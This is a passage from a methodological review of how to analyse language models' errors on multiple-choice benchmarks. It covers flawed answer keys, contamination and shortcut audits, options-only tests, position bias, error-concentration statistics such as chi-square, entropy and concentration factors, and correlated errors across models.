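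Flagged items account for a large share of the better models' errors. The published percentages correspond to 230 test items, of which 53 (23 per cent) were flagged. Llama-2 7B, one of the weakest models, made 82 errors, 24 of them (29 per cent) on flagged items. GPT-4 made 39 errors, 23 of them (59 per cent) on flagged items.

This is a serious problem for any claim that models favour plausible answers over true ones. There is no fact about how Ash will feel beyond what people consider likely. If most people consider "proud" most likely, a model that chooses it has given a different answer from whoever set the key, but it has not chosen plausibility over truth. On the other 77.6 per cent of items, the keyed answer was the option that people found most plausible, or tied for it. A model that misses one of those has usually chosen something *less* plausible, which is evidence against the claim,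 at least if plausibility is defined by people's judgments. Testing the claim requires items whose answer depends on something other than likelihood, such as grammar in the nurse-and-patient item.

### Marking benchmarks by examiners' rules

Teachers and examiners have long had rules against badly written items. The BenchMarker toolkit uses language models to apply 19 of these rules to AI benchmarks. The rules come from a 2006 study of nursing examinations by Marie Tarrant and colleagues. Among other things, the stem must state the whole problem, there must be one best answer, distractors must be plausible, and options must match in length and grammar. A language model checks each rule separately, with a definition and six examples in its prompt.

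The toolkit's last two checks are for contamination and for shortcuts in the options. To check for contamination, it searches the web for the stem and key, and a model judges whether the item itself appears in the results. If it does, the item may also be in other models' training data. The check for shortcuts builds on the options-only test described below.

Balepur and colleagues compared these automatic judgements with human ones using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The best model reached 0.53 for writing faults in AI benchmarks, 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.44 for contamination. This agreement is moderate, so the toolkit's figures for whole benchmarks are estimates, and a flag on a single item is only a reason to check it.

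All of the HellaSwag items in the audit broke at least two rules, and the average item broke about eight. This is less serious for the study of errors than it seems, because HellaSwag's unfinished stems break a rule by design. The 18 per cent of items that appeared to have more than one correct answer are more worrying. The toolkit also found options of unequal length in 52 per cent of items, which is a concern because length can affect a model's choice regardless of content.

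TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The audit found 47 per cent of its items online, and a model that has memorised the answer to one of these items will get it right even if it strongly favours plausible falsehoods. The audit also found two or more writing faults in 97 per cent of the items.

Models scored higher on contaminated items and lower on badly written ones. Across the 12 benchmarks in the audit, ten models averaged 81 per cent on contaminated items and 76 per cent on the rest. On items with two or more writing faults they averaged 75 per cent, compared with 83 per cent on the rest. If every benchmark counts equally, the contamination gap shrinks to about two points and the writing-fault gap grows slightly. Neither comparison establishes a cause, since badly written items may also be about harder subjects. But if both effects are real, they partly cancel in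 a total score, because contamination removes errors and bad writing adds them. They do not cancel in a study of wrong answers, where the errors would come disproportionately from badly written items.

The faults also affected which model ranked first. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third of the ten models on the full set, but first, with 96 per cent, on the set without items that had two or more writing faults. It scored 91 per cent on random samples of the same size, so removing the faulty items cut its error rate by more than half.

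### Repairs that bring new faults

BenchMarker can compare several repaired benchmarks with the older versions. The extra distractors generated for MMLU-Pro lowered average accuracy from 79 per cent on MMLU to 63 per cent, as intended. But the share of items with implausible distractors also rose, from 7 to 17 per cent, and the share with a "distractor" that was actually correct rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from models choosing correct answers that are marked wrong.

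The generated distractors may be no worse individually, since the larger number of distractors per item could explain the increase in faulty items. If each distractor has the same independent chance of being correct, that chance is about 3.4 per cent when 10 per cent of items with three distractors are faulty, and about 2.7 per cent when 22 per cent of items with nine are. Either way, a model can be marked wrong for a sound choice if an item has even one extra correct answer.

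GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, reduced the share of items with several correct answers from 18 to 4 per cent. But the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68 to 79 per cent, perhaps because the filter was automatic. Balepur and colleagues also gave three recent models TruthfulQA items with a list of each item's faults and asked for corrected versions. Between 26 and 32 per cent of the rewritten items had no faults, and more than half had a new fault.

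### Hiding the question

In an options-only test, the model has to choose an option without seeing the stem. A score above chance means that the options contain some information about which of them is the key. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test with four open models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The highest score was 58.5 per cent, by Llama-2 70B on HellaSwag, where people wrote the keys and a model wrote the distractors.

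The researchers then tried to find out how the models did it. To test for memorised answers, they showed the stem with four identical options or with blank ones, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could succeed. The models hardly ever beat the baseline. Next, they asked the models to judge each option alone as true or false. If T is the set of options that a model accepts, its score on the item is

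$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1/4 & \text{if } T \text{ is empty} \\ 0 & \text{if } T \text{ is not empty and lacks the key} \\ 1/|T| & \text{if } T \text{ contains the key} \end{cases}$$

which is the chance of choosing the key by guessing among the accepted options. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than when the models saw all four options together, so the models were apparently getting information from comparing them.

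The models could also sometimes infer the missing question from the options, which is hardly a shallow shortcut. Llama-2 wrote a question to suit each set of ARC options and then answered it. In 43 cases where its question was answerable and led it to the key, 42 per cent of the questions meant the same as the real one.

BenchMarker checks whether models can infer the question from the options. Its models answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and an item counts as having a shortcut only if they choose the correct answer but guess a different question. On TruthfulQA, options-only accuracy was 83 per cent, but only 6 per cent of items had a shortcut by this definition. The true figure could be higher, because a model might choose the correct answer from a superficial cue and separately guess the question, in which case BenchMarker would not count the item.

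A model that knows the subject can also pick the right answer without seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 items from an examination for Ukrainian judges. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the Civil Code can recognise the real phrase from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38 per cent on the whole set with the questions hidden. Always picking the longest option would have scored 28 per cent, and searching the statutes for the options' opening words scored below chance, so neither length nor literal quotation explains the result.

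Ovcharov tried to clean the test by removing every item that Haiku answered correctly from the options alone in at least five of eight option orders. Haiku scored 20 per cent on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5 per cent of them correctly without the stem. An item that one model can't answer from the options alone may therefore still be answerable by a stronger one. Rewriting the distractors failed in a different way. The score fell to 16.8 per cent, which suggests that the new distractors attracted models even without the question.

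A preference for one position can also produce a score above chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29 per cent on the cleaned items, but it answered A on 92 per cent of them, and A happened to be the key on 29 per cent. To remove this effect, Ovcharov placed the key in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options contain and picks position j with probability $q_j$, then $q_j$ is also its accuracy when the key is in position j. Its average accuracy is

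$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{key in position } j) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = \frac{1}{4}$$

however lopsided its preference. On a sample of 400 items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12 per cent of the time with the key in first place and 65 per cent with the key in last place. The average was 36 per cent, so it had a strong habit and was also using the content.

An above-chance score on this test shows that a model can answer some items without their stems. The model may still use the stem when it has one, and its method of answering without the stem may not be trivial. Items can also be faulty when the score is at chance, because the test doesn't always detect a wrong key or a second right answer.

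The option a model picks without the stem is more useful for studying errors than its score. Suppose a model is given only the options "patient, nurse, surgeon, window" and picks "nurse". If it picks "nurse" again when given the sentence too, that is weak evidence that it misread the sentence, because it was already likely to pick that answer.

### Auditing by probability landscape

Rather than asking a judge about each item, Song and Park look at how models distribute their probability over the options. They used letter scoring with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 items each from MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. For every item they calculate two numbers. One is the probability of the model's top choice. The other is the *normalised residual entropy*, which is the entropy of the remaining probability, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With k options and $p'_i$ as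 option i's share of that remainder,

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{i \neq \text{top}} p'_i \log_2 p'_i}{\log_2 (k-1)}$$

If a model gives its top choice 70 per cent and the other three options 10 per cent each, this value is 1. If it gives those three 28, 1 and 1 per cent, the value is about 0.27, because one option has nearly all of the remaining probability.

Each item becomes a point with these two coordinates, and the points of a benchmark form its landscape. The average distance between pairs of points measures how much the items vary for the models. It was smallest for ARC, at 0.40, and largest for MMLU, at 0.48. These averages describe whole benchmarks and do not help to find bad items, because the three models' rankings of items by residual entropy were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.03 to 0.18 depending on the benchmark.

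Song and Park look for suspect items differently, by replacing all the distractors with names of cities. A question about atoms might then offer "isotope", Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. Accuracy rose to between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent on every benchmark. If models still choose a city over the key, something may be wrong with the item.

Thirty items failed across models, and the researchers read them all. In 21 of them, replacing the wrong options with cities had caused the failure. Fifteen of these were negative questions, such as which option is *not* part of an atom, so every city was a correct answer. In the other six, a city happened to fit, as Tokyo does when the question is where to go for blowfish. The remaining nine items had possible faults of their own, including three wrong answer keys, three passages with several reasonable continuations, and the die question with its dates.

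Experts had already reviewed 373 of the MMLU items for a corrected version called MMLU-Redux and found nine faulty. The city-name procedure flagged two items, both among the nine. Adding a language model that looked for unclear wording raised the number flagged to 11, of which four were faulty. Both versions missed more than half of the faults, though with so few cases the detection rates are rough estimates. Items with two correct answers are the most likely to make a reasonable choice look like an error, and the procedure will almost always miss them because replacing the distractors removes the second correct answer and makes the item easy.

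### Checks before a wrong choice counts as evidence

None of these methods finds every fault, but each finds some that the others miss. Before treating a wrong choice as evidence about a model, a researcher should make sure that the item passes the following checks:

1. **The key is right.** At least two people who know the subject answer the item without seeing the key, and both arrive at it.
2. **Every distractor is wrong.** The same people judge each distractor separately and say whether anyone could reasonably defend it.
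3. **The key doesn't depend on plausibility alone.** If the test sets plausibility against truth, people may well rate a distractor as more plausible than the key, but a fact, a calculation or the wording of the text has to make the key correct. If likelihood is the only standard, the key must be the option that people rate highest.
4. **The text is intact.** Someone reads the item exactly as the model received it, after any conversion.
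5. **The options look alike.** The chosen distractor doesn't stand out by its length, grammar or level of detail.
6. **The stem makes a difference.** The model under study takes the options-only test in several orders. If it already favours the same distractor without the stem, the error is not good evidence of a misreading.
7. **The model can recognise the key.** When irrelevant options replace the distractors, the model chooses the key. If it doesn't, a person checks the item again. Negative questions need irrelevant options that are clearly wrong answers.

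Checking only the items that a model got wrong saves a lot of work and is enough to clean up a list of errors, but not to correct the model's accuracy. The score can only go up, because this check removes faulty items scored as errors and keeps those where the model happened to match a wrong answer key.

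## Measuring which wrong answers attract errors

Once the faulty items are out, a researcher can count where the remaining errors fall. If a model chooses distractor i a total of $n_i$ times, and there are D distractors, the error share of distractor i is

$$e_i = \frac{n_i}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_D}$$

The formula excludes correct answers, so it can compare a model that scores 40 per cent with one that scores 90.

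Under the null hypothesis, errors spread evenly, so each of the D distractors receives 1/D of them. A model that guesses blindly would produce this pattern, but so would a model that finds the distractors equally attractive for different reasons. An even spread therefore does not prove that the model is guessing.

To add up errors over many items, the researcher has to sort the distractors into types, such as "fits the topic", "misreads the sentence" and "filler", before looking at the model's answers. If the researcher instead labels each item's most popular wrong option "the attractive one" after seeing the results, even blind guessing will seem to favour that option. With three distractors and three errors per item, a blind guesser would put 63 per cent of its errors there on average, because one option usually comes out ahead by luck.

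### A clear but modest preference

Suppose a model makes 200 errors on items with one distractor of each type. It picks the option that fits the topic 110 times, the misreading 50 times and the filler 40 times, so the error shares are 55, 25 and 20 per cent. An even spread would put 66.7 errors on each. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from that expectation:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(n_i - n/D)^2}{n/D} = \frac{43.3^2 + 16.7^2 + 26.7^2}{66.7} \approx 43$$

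where n is the total number of errors. The statistic has D − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom. If errors really spread evenly, a value above 6 would turn up about 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 43 about once in two billion tries. The model clearly has a preference.

How strong is it? One answer is the normalised entropy of the error shares, which is 0 if one distractor takes all the errors and 1 if they spread evenly:

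$$\frac{-\sum_i e_i \log_2 e_i}{\log_2 D} = \frac{1.44}{1.58} \approx 0.91$$

By this measure the errors are still close to evenly spread. Entropy falls slowly as errors concentrate on one distractor, and it would reach 0.5 only if that distractor took about 84 per cent of the errors and the other two split the rest. The preference in the example is certain but modest, and it does not explain 45 per cent of the errors.

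Chi-square is often large only because the model made many errors. If the same model had made only 20 errors, split 11, 5 and 4, the shares and the entropy would be identical, but chi-square would drop to 4.3. If errors were equally likely to fall on each wrong option, chi-square would be at least that high about 12 per cent of the time. A report on a model's errors therefore needs both entropy and chi-square.

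### Repeated answers to the same items

The chi-square test assumes that errors are independent, which they are not when testers ask a model the same items several times, as they often do. Suppose the 200 errors came from 20 items asked ten times each, and the model picked the same wrong option each time it saw a given item. It then made only 20 independent choices, split 11, 5 and 4, and the correct chi-square value is 4.3 rather than 43.

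A model can give the same wrong answer most of the times it is asked a question. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 answers to only 394 different questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases. In 48 per cent of those consistent cases, the repeated answer was wrong.

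A *clustered bootstrap* takes this into account:

1. Draw items at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Keep all the answers to an item together.
2. Calculate the error share in this new sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

If the 200 errors were independent, the 55 per cent share would have an uncertainty range of roughly 48 to 62 per cent. If they came from 20 items with ten identical answers each, the range would be about 33 to 77 per cent, which just includes the one-third expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Because each participant wrote their own prompt, Ding resampled the participants and then the questions within each participant's set. Ding also checked the main results by resampling questions alone.

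Answers to different questions can also depend on each other. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, used the same random seed for all the questions in one pass over a benchmark. The sampling program then used the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favoured the letter B on one question favoured it on many others. When every answer had its own seed, Ali's test detected no such dependence in any of 12 runs.

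### Entropy and concentration

Physics teachers faced the problem of interpreting wrong answers long before language models existed. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, want to help a teacher decide whether a class shares a misconception or is merely confused. They start from the entropy that the wrong answers would have if they spread evenly. With $p_K$ as the proportion of students who choose the key, it is

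$$dH = -(1-p_K)\log_2\!\left(\frac{1-p_K}{D}\right)$$

They then calculate the entropy dH′ of the wrong answers that students actually gave, and ask how many equally popular distractors would have produced it. Call this number D′. The proportion of correct answers cancels out of the equation, which leaves

$$D' = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i e_i \log_2 e_i$$

If the 200 errors in the worked example came from 500 answers, then $p_K$ is 0.6, dH is 1.16 bits, dH′ is 1.10 bits and D′ is 2.7. The errors are as spread out as if the model had chosen evenly among 2.7 distractors. D′ is a kind of average, so it need not be a whole number. Dividing it by D gives a scaled version that can be compared across items with different numbers of options.

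Diener and colleagues describe the method as independent of sample size. This is true of the formula, but what a result can establish still depends on sample size. In their table of invented classes, a class with a single wrong answer gets D′ = 1, the same as a class in which ten students all chose the same distractor.

They tried the measure on two groups of physics students in Botswana, one of 48 and one of 206. The students took a mechanics test whose common misconceptions earlier researchers had identified from interviews. On seven hard items with strongly concentrated errors, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers matched the misconception documented for that item. The ranking of all 47 items by concentration was also similar in the two groups, with a rank correlation of 0.78. So a low D′ can point to a real shared mistake, at least on a test designed around such mistakes.

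An older measure squares the counts instead of taking logarithms. Bao and Redish (2001), in *Concentration analysis*, define a *concentration factor* over all m options, including the key. With N answers in total,

$$C = \frac{\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{m}-1}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i^2}}{N} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

C is 0 when the answers spread evenly and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. A high score forces C up, because most answers then fall on the key. For this reason Bao and Redish also define a version for wrong answers only, written Γ:

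$$\Gamma = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{D}-1}\left(\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D} e_i^2} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

In the worked example Γ is about 0.14, which agrees with the entropy that the preference is modest. But the two measures can rank a pair of items in opposite orders, as in this case from Diener and colleagues, where each item has four distractors:

| Wrong answers on each distractor | Largest error share | D′ | Γ |
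|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 1, 1, 1 | 79% | 2.13 | 0.59 |
| 7, 5, 0, 0 | 58% | 1.97 | 0.43 |

Squaring gives most weight to the largest group, so the 11-1-1-1 item is more concentrated according to Γ. Entropy is more sensitive to how many options are chosen, and the three stray answers raise it, so according to D′ the 7-5 item is more concentrated.

Diener and colleagues prefer D′ here, but they recommend Γ for a second, similar pair (10-1-1-1 against 5-5). Γ, or the largest error share, is the better choice for both pairs if the aim is to find out whether one kind of distractor draws a model's errors. In the items with three rarely chosen wrong options, another wrong option attracts far more errors than the rest, while in the other items two wrong options each attract many errors.

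Neither measure accounts for what the options mean. One of Bao and Redish's questions had two distractors that expressed the same mistaken belief, that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. Before a conventional physics course, 27 per cent of students chose one of these and 42 per cent the other. After the course, the figures were 8 and 38 per cent, and Γ rose from 0.29 to 0.55. The belief accounted for about 90 per cent of the wrong answers both times, so the rise in Γ does not show that a misconception had taken hold. Γ rose because the wrong answers had become more concentrated on one of the two options. Researchers should therefore merge distractors that stand for the same mistake before calculating either measure, and adjust the null hypothesis to match. If two of three distractors stand for the same mistake, together they should attract two-thirds of the errors by chance.

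### Models' errors and students' errors

Researchers can use student data to rank distractors without looking at the model's answers. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Naiming Liu, Shashank Sonkar and Richard Baraniuk used 3,202 four-option questions from three educational platforms, covering mathematics, science, social science, humanities and reading comprehension. At least 50 students had answered each question, and more than 5 per cent had got it wrong. The researchers tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using both letter scoring and text-likelihood scoring.

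They first compared the probability that a model gave each distractor with the proportion of students who chose it. For the five models in their main comparison, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.37 under letter scoring and 0.13 to 0.18 under text-likelihood scoring. Each question contributes only three points to such a comparison, one per distractor, so the results are likely to be quite noisy.

They then looked only at the questions a model answered incorrectly. For each error they calculated an *alignment score*, which is the proportion of students who chose the model's wrong option divided by the proportion who chose the most popular wrong option. Suppose B, C and D are wrong, and 30 per cent of students choose B, 20 per cent choose C and 15 per cent choose D. A model that picks B scores 1, and a model that picks C scores 20/30, or 0.67.

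Average alignment scores were 0.73 to 0.80 under letter scoring and 0.65 to 0.69 under text-likelihood scoring. Guessing evenly among the three distractors also scores well on this scale, averaging 0.72 in the 30/20/15 example. The published figures are consistent with the second and third most popular distractors typically attracting about two-thirds and one-sixth as many students as the first. If so, guessing evenly would score about 0.61 over the whole dataset.

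Error shares are easier to interpret, because an even spread would put 33 per cent of errors on the students' most common wrong answer:

| Model | Errors, letter scoring | Share on students' top wrong answer | Errors, text-likelihood scoring | Share on students' top wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 2,079 | 38.7% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 2,116 | 39.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 794 | 56.5% | 1,630 | 41.3% |
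| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 1,352 | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 1,323 | 42.6% |

Across all ten models, the share was 49 to 59 per cent under letter scoring and 39 to 44 per cent under text-likelihood scoring. For Qwen 72B, the normalised entropy is 0.86 with letters and 0.98 with text likelihood. The text-likelihood pattern still differs clearly from an even spread (chi-square is about 55), but it is too weak to help much in predicting a particular error.

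The researchers suggest that the two methods differ because students compare the options, which a model can do only under letter scoring. This is plausible, but the two columns also describe different sets of errors. Qwen 72B made three times as many errors under text-likelihood scoring, so it must have missed many questions that it answered correctly when it saw the list of options. On those questions, the wrong option may have scored highest because its wording was common or predictable, which has little to do with what confuses students. Comparing the methods only on questions that the model misses under both would help separate these explanations.

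The position of the options could also contribute. If students and models saw the options in the same order and both favoured certain positions, such as the early ones, their errors would agree under letter scoring even if they shared no misconceptions. Text-likelihood scoring would remove that source of agreement.

### When models choose the same wrong option

Models' wrong answers resemble those of other models more than those of students. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. On a leaderboard of 71 models and four-option questions, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42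 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Agreement of this kind follows from the popularity of particular distractors. If two models choose independently, and each picks distractor i with probability $q_i$ when it errs, they agree with probability

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} q_i^2$$

which is the same sum of squares that appears in Γ. Shares of 55, 25 and 20 per cent give 40.5 per cent agreement. To reach 60 per cent, one distractor would need to attract about three-quarters of both models' errors. The models need not be copies of each other for this to happen, as long as something draws them to the same option.

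Models may choose the same wrong answers partly because they have shared origins. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement, and so was sharing an architecture. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models trained on much of the same text could also have learned the same false statements, or the same associations between a topic and an answer.

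More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models may be converging. Faulty items, which make up a larger share of strong models' errors, would produce the same pattern. When the answer key is wrong, strong models agree because they all choose the true answer, which is marked as an error.

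*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some direct evidence that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. All 37 models in the study got 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro wrong. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23 per cent of them. This is higher than one in nine because some options would be chosen more often than others by chance. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Such faults were rare among the 160 questions, so they cannot explain all the agreement. But when nearly every model picks the same "wrong" answer, the answer key is the first thing to check.

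Agreement on errors also limits the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same distractor 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

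The paper attributes the agreement to shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong option. That may be correct, but an agreement rate cannot establish it. A figure like 87 per cent also depends on how it counts questions that only one or two models miss, since agreement is automatic when only one model fails. Better evidence would come from testing unrelated models on questions that experts have checked, with the options in a different order for each model.

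### Letter and position habits

A tendency to choose one letter can look exactly like a preference for one kind of content. Suppose a model answers A 60 per cent of the time regardless of the question, and divides its other answers equally among B, C and D. If the key is always D and the distractor that fits the topic is always A, that distractor receives 69 per cent of the errors. The tendency can also hide a real preference. If half of a model's errors come from always answering A and the other half from choosing the option that fits, that option receives only 50 per cent of the errors on a test that never puts it at A.

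Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested models on questions with no meaningful content. Their test, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 "questions" of five to twenty random words, each with four options of one to six random words and a correct answer chosen at random. Knowledge cannot help, so accuracy should be 25 per cent. They gave 13 open models five worked examples followed by a question. With the options in their original order, accuracy was about 25 per cent.

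Then they moved every correct answer to the same position, in the worked examples as well as in the questions. Some models now scored above 95 per cent, and none averaged below 40. GPT-OSS referred to the example answers in its reasoning, while Qwen3-8B used the pattern without mentioning it.

The result shows that these models pick up a regularity from the examples, not that they have a fixed preference for one letter. Five examples with the same answer letter are a much stronger hint than an ordinary benchmark gives. Still, if researchers move the correct answers to test for position bias, moving them in the examples too can create the effect that the test is supposed to measure.

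Nowak and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the letters with dashes and asking for the full text of the answer. With both changes, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25 per cent on NonsenseQA, although Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above that. Asking for the full text made more difference than removing the letters. Across five real benchmarks, the changes cut the variance in accuracy between key positions to about a third of what it had been, but on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, they made almost no difference on average. Using dashes does not remove position, because the options still appear in some order.

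One model with a strong bias toward a particular answer letter can distort a study of many models. Ali gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what differences in overall skill would produce. Such groups might reveal knowledge that some models lack. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern moved with the letter and hardly at all with the question. Much of it came from Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81 per cent of the time and so tended to get questions right when the correct answer was A. Without that model, only a smaller excess over the effect of overall skill remained.

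Some researchers estimate position habits statistically instead of moving the options. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted one large model to the letter probabilities of 189 language models on 31,554 items. In its central part, option k of item i has the following score for language model j, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$u_{jik} = s_j\,(a_{ik}\,\theta_j + c_{ik} + \delta_{jk})$$

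Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $c_{ik}$ is the option's basic appeal, and $a_{ik}$ describes how that appeal changes with ability. The term $\delta_{jk}$ is the model's tendency to choose position k, and $s_j$ controls how sharply the model concentrates its probability. A further term allows for a guessing pattern when an item is too hard for the model.

Fei and colleagues found that knowing which distractor a model favours roughly doubles the information an item gives about the model's ability. Ranking the models by their wrong answers alone gave almost the same order as the full data, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so errors are far from random. But with this formula, a preference for position A that all the models share could be mistaken for the appeal of the options printed there, because the scores stay the same if every model favours A a little more and every option at A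 is correspondingly less appealing.

Rotating the options avoids this difficulty. It puts every option in each position equally often, as Ovcharov did with the key in the options-only test, so a model that chooses by position alone picks each option equally often. In the nurse-and-patient item, a model that always answers B picks "nurse" in the original order and "patient", "window" and "surgeon" in the three rotations. It gets one answer right and picks each distractor once. A model drawn to "nurse" picks it in all four positions.

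Rotation keeps the options in the same sequence, so "nurse" comes directly after "patient" in three of the four orders. If a model tended to choose the option after the correct one, random shuffling would reveal it, but rotation would not.

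## Tests in which each wrong option stands for a particular misreading

Rotating the options shows whether a model chooses by position. To find out which kinds of wrong answer it tends to choose, researchers need wrong options that differ in known ways. Some test designers therefore label each wrong option with the mistake it represents, then compare how often models choose each kind.

Comparing how often a model picks each type of wrong option is simplest when every item has exactly one option of each type. With three types, each would then account for a third of the errors if the errors were spread evenly. The labels show only which misreading the test-writer had in mind for each option, and a model may have chosen it for a different reason.

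### Proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese

Haj Ahmed and Grissom built three such tests with their ADAGE method. Each item describes a short modern situation, and the task is to choose which of four proverbs fits it best. A language model wrote ten situations for each proverb and had to avoid the proverb's content words, so matching words does not help.

Each proverb is also given a theme, such as "patience and perseverance", and a program groups similar themes into clusters. Each item then gets three distractors: a proverb from the same cluster as the key, a near-match from outside that cluster, and a random proverb from another cluster. The near-match is the proverb whose embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, is most similar to the key's. A cap on similarity keeps out near-synonyms of the key.

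In one Japanese item, a mathematics teacher scans exam papers twice and checks them for misprints before handing them out. The options are:

| Proverb, translated literally | Role in the item |
|---|---|
| Experience is worth more than a tortoise's shell | Near-match |
| Tap the stone bridge before crossing | Key |
| An inch ahead is darkness | Same theme |
| Ten people, ten colours | Random |

The correct answer means roughly "look before you leap". Seven of the 14 models missed the item, and four of those chose the tortoise. The tortoise proverb suggests wisdom, which suits a teacher, but it praises experience rather than caution. If seven models chose at random among the three wrong options, at least four would pick the tortoise about 17 per cent of the time, so the example illustrates the design but is weak evidence that models prefer that option.

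The totals over all items and models are more informative:

| | Arabic | Amharic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,222 | 716 | 100 |
| Accuracy of the best model | 70.1% | 41.3% | 93.0% |
| Errors on the near-match | 34.4% | 32.9% | 34.2% |
| Errors on the same-theme proverb | 31.2% | 34.7% | 35.8% |
| Errors on the random proverb | 26.9% | 32.4% | 30.1% |
| Sum of the three shares | 92.5% | 100.0% | 100.1% |

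The Arabic shares add up to only 92.5 per cent, and the paper does not explain why. The missing 7.5 per cent would be almost 600 errors, so invalid replies cannot account for it, because the models gave only one in Arabic. If the missing errors were spread like the others, the shares would be about 37, 34 and 29 per cent. But if they were all choices of random proverbs, the random share would be 34.4 per cent, the same as the near-match share, and the apparent preference for near-matches over random proverbs would disappear.

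In Amharic, the difference in errors between same-theme and random distractors is only 2.3 points. In describing their method, Haj Ahmed and Grissom nevertheless write that same-theme distractors attract "substantially more errors" than random ones in all three languages. Their error analysis is more accurate. In it, they call the Amharic distribution nearly flat and attribute this to the models' poor command of the language, which is plausible because most of the models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

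The Japanese difference is larger, at 5.7 points, but comes from only about 440 errors. If errors were equally likely to fall on each wrong option, a chi-square at least as high as the observed value of about 2.3 would occur nearly a third of the time. The 100 items also appear to cover only about ten proverbs, since each proverb has ten situations and the test keeps them together. One unusually attractive distractor could shift the shares by several points.

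The results don't show, in any of the three languages, whether theme or similarity to the key matters more. The near-match leads in Arabic, and the same-theme proverb leads in the other two. The clusters also overlap heavily, scoring between 0.05 and 0.08 on a standard measure of separation where 1 means clearly distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones. A "same-theme" proverb may therefore be hardly closer in theme than the near-match is.

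The best evidence for a real preference comes from Gemma 3 27B, the most accurate model on the Arabic test. Its errors show a gap of 16.2 percentage points between near-matches and random proverbs. If that gap is a difference in error shares and the model's approximately 365 errors were independent, the gap is roughly four standard errors from zero. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, even though the true uncertainty is greater because the items cover only about 120 proverbs and a proverb's near-match probably stays the same across its ten situations.

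Gemma 3 270M, a model with a hundredth as many parameters, spread its errors evenly over all three types. This happened because it answered D on 89.6 per cent of the Arabic items and the options were shuffled, not because it guessed at random.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom also measured how often different models chose the same wrong option. For each item, they calculated the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular distractor. This share averaged 0.65 in Arabic, 0.62 in Japanese and 0.53 in Amharic, which they compare with 0.33 for an even spread. That baseline is too low, because one distractor usually gets more than a third of the wrong answers by chance. Given the number of models that the paper lists as solving each item, random choice among the distractors would give roughly 0.6 in Arabic and Japanese and 0.5 in Amharic. Only the Arabic figure is clearly higher. The small excess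 in Amharic could be explained by models favoring the same answer letter, since Aya 8B answered C on 611 of the 716 items and Aya 35B did so on 429.

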